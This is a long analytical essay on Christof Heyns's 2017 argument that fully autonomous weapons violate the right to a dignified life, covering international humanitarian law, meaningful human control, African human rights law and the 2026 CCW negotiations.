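# Christof Heyns on autonomous weapons and the right to a dignified life: the argument of his 2017 article and the replies to it

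## Christof Heyns, his 2017 article and the law behind it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2017 the South African jurist Christof Heyns argued in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that states should ban such weapons wherever people lack meaningful control over them, even if the weapons hit the right targets more often than soldiers do. He based this argument on the rights to life and dignity, which he combined in the idea of a "dignified life", a phrase from African human rights law. He had no special objection to autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, and he thought commanders might sometimes have a duty to use them.

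Heyns (1959–2021) made his career at the University of Pretoria. He directed its Centre for Human Rights from 1999 to 2006 and was dean of law from 2007 to 2010, according to *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)*, an obituary by two colleagues, Bradlow and Viljoen (2021). From 2010 to 2016 he was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killing. He then sat until 2020 on the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He also belonged to a working group on unlawful killings at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose interpretation of the right to life was his source for the phrase "dignified life". The 2017 article reflects his background in the law on killing by states and his limited background in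 disarmament.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Heyns's definition was already in use when he first used it in a report to the Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He pointed out there that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both worked with it, although Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and the Department did not. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" in that report, but later dropped "lethal" because police forces might fit the same platforms with less deadly weapons.

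The operator of a remotely piloted drone may sit half a world away from the target but still picks it and presses the button. With an autonomous weapon, a person switches the system on, and on-board computers later determine whom to attack and when. In the chapter *Autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) wrote that drones made soldiers physically absent from the battlefield and that autonomy makes them psychologically absent as well.

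Engineers and lawyers describe this difference by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A drone has a human in the loop, so it fires only when a person decides to. With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets and fires by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With humans out of the loop, the machine completes the attack without them. Heyns doubted that having a human on the loop would work in practice. If the machine decides in nanoseconds, from data the supervisor cannot inspect, the supervisor has no real power to override it, and he counted such a system as autonomous. Even with humans out of the loop, someone sets the machine's goals and activates it, which he called taking part in the "wider loop".

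"Autonomous" also differs from "automatic". An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured setting and responds predictably. An autonomous system works in an open and changing environment, and its behaviour may surprise its builders, especially in war and when it meets other autonomous machines. By 2017 Heyns had added machine learning as another source of surprise, since a system that learns changes its behaviour with experience. In 2013 he had warned that "autonomous" does not imply anything like free will. In 2017 he was a little less strict and allowed that unpredictable machines have something that might resemble it.

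The definition covers weapons that navies and armies have owned for decades. Heyns's 2013 list of systems with some autonomy included the Phalanx, a US shipboard gun that detects and engages incoming missiles, and the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that seeks out and destroys radar emitters. He maintained that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. The definition is therefore too broad to identify what states should ban. By 2017 Heyns was using "autonomous weapon" in the broad sense and "full autonomy" for the only case he wanted to ban, in which a machine selects and attacks people without meaningful human control. Control is meaningful if it is enough for some person to be the real decision-maker and answerable for the result.

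### When the law permits killing in war

Two bodies of international law apply to these weapons. Human rights law applies at all times. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the "arbitrary" deprivation of life. In peacetime, this means an official may kill only at the last moment, when nothing else will save another life. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight and whom they must spare.

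The right to life still applies in war, but what counts as an "arbitrary" killing changes. Heyns relies here on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. In the conduct of hostilities, international humanitarian law (IHL) determines whether a killing is arbitrary, so an attack that breaks IHL and kills someone also violates the right to life. Heyns adds, citing the European Court of Human Rights, that the right requires accountability when a state takes life arbitrarily, and that a lack of accountability is itself a violation.

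Because of this link between the two bodies of law, attacks by machines that fail IHL's targeting standards also violate human rights law, and Heyns needs no new theory to object to them. Machines that meet those standards are harder for him to argue against, because IHL permits attacks on a great many people.

International humanitarian law lets a commander target people by status or by conduct. Soldiers are the main example of targeting by status. A member of the enemy's armed forces is a lawful target even when asleep, and the attacker need not show that the soldier was threatening anyone at the time. The reasoning is that war is a contest between organised forces, and every member of a force shares in its power to do harm. The same status gives soldiers of a state's army a licence to fight, so an enemy who captures them may not punish them merely for having fought. Civilians have no such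 licence, and they are protected from attack unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat* and become protected again.

The attack itself must then satisfy three rules. Distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians, and an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to limit civilian casualties. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store next to a block of flats. Distinction permits the attack because the store is a military object. Proportionality depends on how many residents the explosion is likely to kill and how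 much the loss of the ammunition would hurt the enemy that week. Precaution may mean waiting until the block is empty, or calling off the strike when a school bus pulls up.

Proportionality is the loosest of these rules. Lawyers assess the attack as a whole, using what the attacker could expect beforehand and the standard of a "reasonable military commander". There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The rule also permits some civilian deaths, which Heyns does not dispute. A machine could therefore kill bystanders as well as soldiers without breaking IHL.

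### The 2013 report and the first debate among states

Heyns's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, Philip Alston, had raised robotic weapons at the UN in 2010 and asked for urgent study. Heyns went further in April 2013, in report A/HRC/23/47. He called on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons, until states had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. He urged haste because he feared that vested interests might block any control once the weapons existed.

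Most of the report concerns accuracy, responsibility and the temptation to go to war when one's own soldiers run no risk. The argument of the 2017 article begins in paragraphs 89 to 97. Heyns says there that most legal and moral codes assume a human makes the decision to take a life. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to have a person in command of them, and the Martens Clause, an old and binding rule of IHL, appeals to "the principle of humanity". Heyns takes a stronger claim from the philosopher Peter Asaro, that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, so any killing without one is arbitrary. The question he calls overriding is whether it would still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, even if they could comply with IHL and saved lives on average.

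He gives several reasons for thinking so. Someone has to bear the moral burden of each death, and a machine cannot. The generation that made the military decisions of two world wars went on to found the United Nations, and he takes this as a sign of what human responsibility for killing can do over time. Soldiers also sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, whereas a machine built to the legal minimum will never do more than that. But in 2013 he stated the conclusion only as a conditional: if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no degree of technical competence can justify the weapons. The word "dignity" does not occur in these nine paragraphs.

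States debated the report on 30 May 2013, the first time that governments had discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum. Wareham (2013), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, transcribed their statements in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. About two dozen states spoke, and none opposed further discussion. Pakistan thought a moratorium too weak and proposed a ban modelled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers. Its delegate argued that a war in which one side risks only money is one-sided killing. Sierra Leone and Cuba backed the moratorium, though Cuba's delegate did so only orally, as the country's written statement had not mentioned it.

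The main resistance came from the United Kingdom, which said that existing law was sufficient and that it had no plans to support a ban. The British campaign group Article 36 reported, in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, that the UK had also rejected the moratorium, but in the transcript its delegate speaks only of a ban. The United States took neither side on a ban. Its delegate noted that the Aegis and Patriot missile defences already met the report's definition when run in a supervised autonomous mode. France said it neither had nor wanted robots that could fire independently.

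Much of the disagreement was about venue. The UK, the US and the European Union thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place, and France and Brazil instead named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The talks went there and were still there in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused that month to accept the word "negotiate" and that states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

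### From a pause to a ban

Heyns changed his position publicly, well before 2017. His speeches to the CCW appear in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter of collected texts by the Special Rapporteurs. In May 2014 he asked whether the right to life or the right to dignity should give way if autonomous weapons saved civilians but compromised the dignity of the people they targeted. He saw no quick answer, but thought the closest thing to a solution was a middle way in which technology assists human decisions up to a point.

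In April 2015 Heyns told the same forum that he had proposed only a moratorium in 2013 partly to give himself and his listeners time to think. He now held that fully autonomous weapons should be banned, and that if they could save lives, this was "a benefit we have to do without". Two things had changed. Delegates were converging on meaningful human control as a test, which gave him a way to separate the weapons to keep from the weapons to forbid. His own reasoning had also changed. He first said that dignity at some point prevails over life, then offered what he thought was a more accurate version, that the right to life, properly understood, is already a right to a dignified life.

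The rewording changes what a defender of a ban has to argue, though the same lives would be lost either way. Under the first wording, a ban sacrifices some people's right to life for other people's dignity, and its defender has to explain why dignity weighs more. Under the second, Heyns can deny that he is ranking the two rights.

Heyns first recommended the ban in a UN report in March 2016, when he and Maina Kiai, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, reported on the policing of assemblies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN rapporteurs call for ban* noted that earlier UN reports had recommended a moratorium at most. That September, Heyns told the General Assembly that life-and-death decisions by machines would violate "the right to a dignified life".

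The 2017 article drew on two academic texts from 2016, as well as the speeches and the 2013 report. One is the Cambridge chapter, whose subtitle refers to living a dignified life and dying a dignified death. The other, *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS)*, published in *Human Rights Quarterly*, developed from the May 2014 speech and deals with policing. In it, Heyns (2016) argued that the case against full autonomy is even stronger in policing than in war, because police officers have a duty to protect the public and because human rights law demands a more personal judgement before anyone uses force.

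### The article's two questions

Heyns published the article in the *South African Journal on Human Rights* in April 2017. It addresses two questions about autonomous weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?", and then discusses meaningful human control. It closes with the case that troubles him most, in which fully autonomous weapons would save lives.

Under the question "Can they do it?", Heyns asks whether the results of machine targeting can match or beat those of human targeting under the rules of IHL. He compares machines with how people actually perform, since soldiers make mistakes too. He imagines a kind of Turing test, in which experts look at the outcomes of attacks and try to tell which ones machines carried out. The concern here is the risk to people whom IHL protects, such as civilians and the wounded. Many writers think no further inquiry is needed once machines meet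 this standard.

The second question, "should they do it?", is whether it matters that no human made the decision to kill, even when the weapon has hit a lawful target or killed no more bystanders than IHL permits. If it does matter, more accurate targeting cannot make the weapon acceptable. Heyns gives two answers. The first is that killing without human deliberation is arbitrary. This answer and "can they do it?" both fall under the argument from the right to life, which the next section covers. The second is that such killing treats a person as an object. This is the argument from dignity, which the following section examines along with its roots in African law.

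## The argument from the right to life

Heyns makes three claims about the right to life, and a critic could accept one while rejecting the others. The first is that machines may kill people whom IHL protects, and the second is that there may be nobody to hold responsible when they do. The third is that a killing that no human has considered is arbitrary, even if the target was lawful. Better technology could resolve the worry about accuracy, and Heyns allows that legal reform might resolve the one about accountability. Neither would affect the third claim, so a permanent ban based on the right to life depends mostly on it.

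### Can machines pick the right targets?

Heyns thinks soldiers have a poor record of complying with IHL, but he also has doubts about machines, starting with distinction. A man carrying a rifle could be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, a civilian who has joined the fighting, a police officer or a hunter, and only some of them are lawful targets. To tell them apart, a machine needs good sensors, some grasp of context and a working version of legal definitions that people apply by judgement. Heyns thinks humans might often do this better.

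Heyns also thought machines could make targeting decisions better than soldiers. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to stay alive. A ground robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires at it. This would respect the presumption of civilian status and, over many encounters, could save many lives. Identification is also easier when the enemy is a regular army and few civilians are nearby. But Heyns noted that most wars now involve irregular fighters, often in cities, and that an attacker can recognise these fighters only by what they do.

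Heyns thought proportionality was a harder problem. The value of a target changes constantly during a war, and the law requires commanders to use "common sense" and "good faith" in weighing it against civilian deaths. He found it hard to imagine that programmers could translate such notions into code, "now or in the future". This part of his argument is dated, because he was picturing software that follows rules written in advance, whereas current AI models learn from data and can discuss a proportionality problem in ordinary language. They don't need a programmer to write a formula for good faith, but that doesn't settle whether their judgement is good enough for decisions about killing.

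Heyns expected machines to take precautions fairly well, since they can hover over a target and calculate the angle of attack least likely to hurt civilians. But he worried about timing, because IHL seems to be based on the assumption that someone on the spot can change the plan at the last minute. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes earlier, at activation.

People would deserve the credit for some of the machines' successes. If a commander sends a weapon into an area without civilians, the commander has already distinguished civilians from combatants, and there is nobody there whom the machine could wrongly kill. Facial recognition is similar, because a person chose whose face the weapon is set to recognize.

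Heyns expected machines to comply with IHL in more and more cases as technology advanced. In 2017 he wrote that no government had officially sanctioned fully autonomous weapons. By November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

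Opinion is split on how accurate autonomous weapons are. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, wrote in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it could hardly envisage realistic combat in which these weapons attacked people without a significant risk of IHL violations. It was also concerned about wounded and surrendering soldiers. The United States told the CCW the same year that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). Both are judgements about what the weapons would do, whereas Heyns's test requires comparing actual attacks by machines and by people in similar circumstances. The armies that hold the records would have to supply that comparison.

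It may also be a mistake to measure the machine's accuracy without considering the person who uses it. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group asked states to guard against bias in data and AI models, and against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends will also approve its errors.

Heyns thinks a machine should have to do better than the average soldier. He would keep the legal rules the same but scrutinise machines more closely, because he holds that more control over the outcome brings more responsibility. He points out that the law expects more of medical specialists than of general practitioners, and that air travel has to be safer than road travel. His better reason is that the standard for soldiers is low in practice, because other soldiers usually judge those accused of wrongdoing and tend to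 sympathise with them. A machine held to that standard would benefit from the same leniency. He does not say how much better than a soldier a machine would have to be.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Accurate machines would still make some mistakes, and someone has to be answerable for them. Heyns concedes that often nobody is held accountable in practice. He thinks accountability must at least be possible in principle, because otherwise people stop recognising the norm.

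An autonomous weapon might meet a situation its designers did not foresee and destroy a bus full of civilians. Jailing or fining the machine would be pointless. The programmer and the commander are better candidates, but Heyns holds that people are responsible only for what they had some control over. The more a weapon decides for itself, the harder it is to fairly blame the people behind it. If they keep meaningful control, investigators can identify them and divide the blame by how much control each had. He adds that even this can fail, because sharing responsibility among everyone in effect leaves no one responsible.

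One reply is that the commander who activates an uncontrollable weapon has made a choice, and a court could convict that commander of recklessness. This works when the danger was foreseeable, but less well when the weapon had a good record and failed unpredictably. Ordinary weapons also fail that way, though. A guided missile with a faulty fin may kill a family without anyone having committed a crime, and few people conclude that guided missiles violate the right to life. Heyns could answer that an autonomous weapon's failure is different because it lies in the choice of whom to kill, which was previously made by a person whom a court could question.

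The expert group agreed in September 2026 that nobody can transfer responsibility for using these weapons to a machine, 日本時事新聞 reports. This principle does not give commanders the control that, in Heyns's view, makes it fair to blame them. He also feared that people would come to treat battlefield errors as technical faults to be fixed with better software. He thought this would change the right to life itself, since accountability is part of that right.

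All of this concerns wrongful killings. It gives no reason to object when a machine kills a lawful target.

### A killing that nobody considered

For lawful targets, Heyns returns to Peter Asaro's claim that IHL implicitly requires a human decision. The argument behind it is that nobody may delegate a power they do not have. Humans have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, so they cannot hand that authority to a machine, and any death that results is an arbitrary deprivation of life.

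The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about applying one's mind, which Heyns supports by comparing weapons with other uses of computers. He thinks people would refuse to let computers act as judges even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human's, and he calls it "unthinkable" that even the most authoritarian regime would let a computer impose the death penalty. Self-driving cars may have to choose whom to hit, but their makers design them to avoid such harm, while weapons exist to inflict it.

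One objection is that computers prevent arbitrariness because they treat like cases alike. Heyns answers that cases in war are seldom alike in every detail, and that machines that learn from experience may begin to behave differently from one another. He also points out that consistency is not good in itself, since genocide is also consistent.

The legal difficulty is that, as Heyns accepts, IHL determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. An attack on an enemy soldier that breaks no rule of IHL is therefore not arbitrary, unless IHL already contains Asaro's requirement. Some states would deny that it does. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the expert group's September 2026 session, Turkey said for the record that the group's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

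Heyns supports the requirement most fully with an analogy to the mandatory death penalty. He argues that a legislature violates the right to life if it requires death for everyone who meets certain criteria, and he cites a Human Rights Committee decision against Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. If a state uses the death penalty at all, a judge must look at the concrete case and conclude that no other punishment will do. The programmer of a targeting algorithm is in the same position as that legislature. The programmer decides in advance that anyone who fits a description may be killed, and nobody looks at the actual case before the killing. A soldier on the spot, like the judge, could have decided that the death was unnecessary.

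But IHL does not give enemy soldiers protections comparable to those criminal law gives defendants. A prisoner facing execution is in custody and threatens no one, whereas a commander may attack a barracks full of sleeping conscripts without considering any of them individually. Heyns acknowledges that war, unlike a courtroom, responds to an emergency, and that nobody has to deliberate over every shot. He asks only that someone apply their mind and "sign off" at some point in the process leading to the attack, which the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon may already have done.

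Older weapons raise the same problem. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after it was laid. The crew that fires a long-range missile approves a target without knowing who will be there when the missile lands. If a killing were arbitrary just because the decision behind it was made in advance, every death from either weapon would violate the right to life. Many states have renounced anti-personnel mines, but hardly anyone thinks that every death from a long-range missile violates the right to life.

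The expert group's chair drew a distinction at the same United Nations session that helps Heyns here. Attackers may choose a group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, or they may give the system a category and let it choose what to engage within that category. The missile crew and the commander who bombs the barracks choose their targets, but no person chooses the victim of a mine or of a machine that searches a district for "enemy fighters". The death penalty analogy has some force against weapons that choose people from a category, and more force the longer they search, because the original decision becomes less informed over time. This is a moral reason for a new rule, but it does not show that IHL already forbids these weapons.

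### Meaningful human control

Heyns took his line between acceptable autonomy and full autonomy from the group Article 36. It had drawn on IHL's principle of humanity to propose that people exercise "meaningful human control" over each attack. The idea appealed to him because judgement, responsibility and deliberation all depend on control, so a single test could cover all his concerns. He admitted that it was very uncertain what the test required.

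Heyns's own version of the test is fairly permissive. The weapon must remain a tool that complements human decisions rather than replacing them, and closeness in time and space matters. But human control need not be complete, or even greater than the machine's. He could foresee a weapon passing the test even if people only programmed it at the start, provided they had a real ability to override it later.

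Heyns gives the example of a high-value enemy commander in a building that also contains uninvolved civilians and computers holding the organisation's plans. If the commander is important enough and the civilians few enough, IHL may allow an air strike that flattens the building. If the attacker instead had a weapon that could go inside, identify the commander and attack nobody else, the civilians and the information on the computers would survive. Heyns thinks people could have meaningful control here, because a human identified the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release.

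If the attacker in this example instead programs the weapon to kill any senior officer it finds, the weapon selects who dies. If it can search the whole city, the people who sent it can no longer foresee whom it will find. If it can wait a month, the commander might surrender before it strikes. Heyns gives no figure for the maximum area or waiting time.

Because Heyns accepts so much, his ban is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. He would probably allow a weapon that searches for one named person soon after launch, and one under a supervisor who has time to stop it. He would still forbid a weapon that selects people by a general description, over an area or period too large for its users to know whom it will encounter, with nobody able to intervene. These forbidden cases matter militarily because armies value autonomy partly for its speed, and that speed makes an override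 useless.

The permissive test also fits badly with Asaro's argument, because Asaro requires that a person has considered the killing. A supervisor who watches in silence with a working override may not have considered anything. Heyns says that human control makes deliberation "at least potentially possible", which is a weaker condition than Asaro's. If the opportunity to deliberate is enough, some killings that nobody considered will not count as arbitrary. If it is not enough, Heyns should reject some of the weapons he accepts. He suggests that deliberative decision-making and meaningful human control "may amount to the same thing", but they are different on his own description of control.

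### Why a lawful weapon might still need a ban

Heyns also argues that a weapon's overall risks can justify banning it, even if no particular killing is shown to be arbitrary. He says someone could conceivably use an anti-personnel landmine in conformity with international standards, but the risk of abuse is so high that states should ban the weapon altogether. He thinks autonomous weapons may be similar. IHL examines attacks one at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over many attacks as people defer to machines on complicated decisions. He says states might have to give up even the weapon in the building, despite its advantages in the good cases, if armies were likely to misuse it where human control is less clear.

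The ICRC similarly warned in August 2026 that states and armed groups could acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons built to attack people, and that these weapons could spread to policing, crime and terrorism.

This is probably Heyns's most practical argument for a ban, but unlike the argument from deliberation, it needs evidence that misuse is likely and would do more harm than lawful use would prevent. Showing that misuse is likely would not be enough, since soldiers and militias often misuse rifles and few people propose taking rifles away from armies. The argument also weakens the distinction Heyns has just drawn, because a weapon could be under meaningful human control and still be banned.

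### The norm Heyns asked for

Heyns worried most that people would lose control over the long-term use of algorithms in war, and he thought only a new legal norm could prevent it. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, of which he was then a member, took a step towards such a norm in General Comment No. 36, which interprets the right to life in Article 6 of the Covenant. According to paragraph 65, autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about legal responsibility, and States should not develop them or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is clear that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant international law.

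This is a condition rather than the ban Heyns wanted. It puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it does not settle what conformity with Article 6 requires. If Asaro is right about deliberation, no fully autonomous weapon could conform, but some could if accuracy and accountability are enough. A general comment also has less force than a treaty, since it interprets the Covenant without adding obligations to it.

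Meanwhile the CCW's expert group worked on a possible instrument, and on 4 September 2026 it adopted a report listing agreed elements. 日本時事新聞 reports that they include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. These resemble the features that reassured Heyns about the weapon in the building. The elements do not include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August the ICRC had asked for a ban on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. Its wording made no exception for meaningful human control, so it went further than Heyns. Such a ban might still not cover the weapon in the building, because the expert group's definition excludes systems whose users determine the specific target and the timing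 of the attack.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. A slower proposal, with a 2028 deadline, had majority support early in the week. The campaign counted its allies in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States preferred a non-binding document, which it said states could put into practice without waiting for ratification and could revise as technology changed. It also held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the outcome:

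| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of states | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of states | 15 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of states | 10 days a year |

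The pro-treaty states made concessions step by step on the last night. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes how the draft went from a "framework protocol" to a "protocol" and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and neither was in the text by half past three.

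Under the mandate, the expert group must consider how existing IHL applies and whether states need to codify or develop it. It must then recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL can forbid and which it can only regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The group starts on 1 March 2027 and works by consensus, so any state can block a recommendation for a protocol.

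The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, but such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

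## The argument from dignity and its basis in African law

Heyns argues that the requirement of human deliberation is meant to protect a dignified life. In his view, the right to life covers more than biological survival, or "bare life", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Giorgio Agamben. IHL may allow the enemy to kill a fighter, but the fighter keeps every other right, including the right to dignity.

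The argument from dignity avoids the main difficulty with the claim that killing without deliberation is arbitrary, because an attack could comply with international humanitarian law and still be degrading. Heyns therefore has to show that a machine degrades people when it selects them for death.

### The person as a target

Heyns starts from Ronald Dworkin's idea that everyone deserves "equal concern and respect", which Heyns takes to mean that each person counts as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Dignity forbids treating someone as a merely useful object, as slavery does, or as an object with no value, as many massacres do. In his view, a fully autonomous weapon reduces its targets to the ones and zeros of its code. It does not distinguish one person's death from the deaths of others who happened to be in range. He thinks this is even clearer for bystanders. But human commanders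 also treat bystanders as numbers when they estimate civilian casualties, so the use of numbers can't fully explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons.

Heyns also objects that the target has nobody to plead with. He concedes that most people under attack in modern war have no real chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity, but argues that full autonomy would remove even the small hope they have now. He thinks this harms people long before any attack, because everyone who knows that a machine may one day kill them lives in a world with less room for mercy. His claim about killing is therefore also a claim about living with dignity. That claim is partly psychological, and Heyns gives little evidence for it. He cites work on the human need for optimism, but that doesn't show that people would feel more hopeless about an algorithm than about a missile crew they will never see.

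### The pilot who did not shoot

Heyns argues that an attack in war now has to pass two barriers: it must be legal, and a human being must also think it necessary and warranted in that case. Full autonomy would remove the second barrier. Sometimes the human decides that a shot is "lawful, but it's awful" and doesn't take it. Heyns gives an example in a footnote. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied B-17 bomber, which would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it. Heyns expects that market pressure may lead manufacturers to build autonomous weapons that use all the force the law allows, which would kill people whom soldiers would have spared.

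Much of this is a prediction about how many people will die, and it could turn out either way. Soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, but they also kill unlawfully. A programmer could make a weapon more restrained than the law requires, like the ground robot in Heyns's example that holds its fire until someone shoots at it. The remaining argument from dignity is that such restraint would not be mercy, because nobody looked at the person and decided to let them live. The Stigler case best supports this argument when the attacker can see the target, as Stigler could.

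### How a life ends, and who ends it

Heyns thinks that the way people die affects the meaning of their lives. He borrows the surgeon Atul Gawande's idea that a life is a story, and that in stories the ending matters. The law also gives some weight to endings. International humanitarian law protects the dignity of the dead, and international law forbids stoning and certain other methods of execution even where a death sentence is lawful. But Heyns admits in a footnote that this comparison is imperfect. A rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer decided to launch it, whereas the rules on execution restrict what the state does to the prisoner's body. Those rules therefore give Heyns's argument little direct support.

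Heyns also argues that autonomous weapons may harm the dignity of the people on whose behalf they kill. Dignity includes the ability to make moral choices and answer for them, and a society that leaves its killing to machines may lose that ability. Weapons under meaningful human control could strengthen it, since they give people more control over the results of their actions. People who know war pass on its moral burden to their children, and Heyns fears that if machines do the killing, later generations will have less reason to prevent the next war.

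This claim has the advantage of not depending on what the victim feels or knows. But it would be difficult to bring to court, because citizens would have to argue that their own government had violated their dignity by killing somebody else.

### The German aviation judgment

Heyns also needs to show that a legal system can put dignity ahead of a larger number of lives. His example is a February 2006 judgment in which the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a civilian aircraft in an attack like those of 11 September 2001. The court ruled this way partly because shooting down the aircraft would violate the dignity of the people on board, even though it might save people in the hijackers' target building. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because the legislature decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a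 certain category of people may be killed. He finds the same fault in the mandatory death penalty and in the programming of fully autonomous weapons.

The passengers were innocent, however, and the court distinguished them from people who use a plane as a weapon. It found that shooting down a plane carrying only such attackers would not violate their dignity, because holding them to the consequences of their choice treats them as responsible persons. A volunteer soldier resembles those attackers in some ways, but a conscript may have had very little choice.

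The judgment fits civilians near a military target better, since they are as innocent as the passengers. But IHL accepts some civilian deaths even when a human orders the attack. A court that applied the German reasoning to war unchanged would also have to condemn many strikes by human pilots, which Heyns does not want.

The comparison with programming is also weak. The court condemned a killing that a human minister would have ordered after considering a real aircraft on a particular day. The law allowed the minister to give the order but did not require it, whereas a mandatory death penalty leaves the judge no choice. The judgment shows that dignity can limit what may be done to save lives, but not that a machine's decision offends dignity when a human's would not.

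### What the African Charter adds

Article 5 of the African Charter gives every individual "the right to the respect of the dignity inherent in a human being" and prohibits slavery, torture and degrading treatment. Heyns's footnote cites it as Article 7, which is about fair trials. He contrasts the Charter with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which refers to dignity only in passing, in an article about people in detention, and with the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not recognise dignity as a right.

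The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because both of those treaties prohibit degrading treatment and a lawyer could make a version of Heyns's argument under either. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with an article on human dignity. The African Commission's draft *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) overlooks this when it describes the African Charter as the only regional human rights instrument with a stand-alone right to dignity.

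The Commission takes Article 5 seriously. In a case against Côte d'Ivoire, which the draft study quotes, it called dignity "the soul of the African human rights system" and said that once a person loses dignity, guaranteeing most other rights is hardly worthwhile. The decisions the study cites deal with matters such as arrest, conditions of detention, disability, minorities and elections, and none deals with how an army kills an enemy fighter. Anyone who took Heyns's argument to the Commission would be asking it to apply Article 5 to a new kind of case.

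### What General Comment No. 3 says about a dignified life

The phrase "dignified life" comes from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), which interprets the right to life in Article 4. In paragraph 3, the Commission reads the Charter as providing for the protection "not only of life in a narrow sense, but of dignified life". It therefore expects states to protect the environment, respond to famines and outbreaks of disease, and run health systems that prevent women from dying in childbirth. Paragraph 6 adds that a dignified life for all requires every right in the Charter to be realised, particularly the right to peace. In paragraph 36, the phrase refers to food, water, ventilation and health care for prisoners.

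People close to the drafting understood the phrase in the same way. In *The right to life in Africa*, Ogendi (2016), writing as a researcher for the working group that drafted the comment, took "dignified life" to mean that the continent's widespread poverty is unacceptable. In Just Security's *The New African Commission General Comment on the Right to Life* (2015), a staff member of the Pretoria unit that supported the working group also connected the phrase with economic, social and cultural rights.

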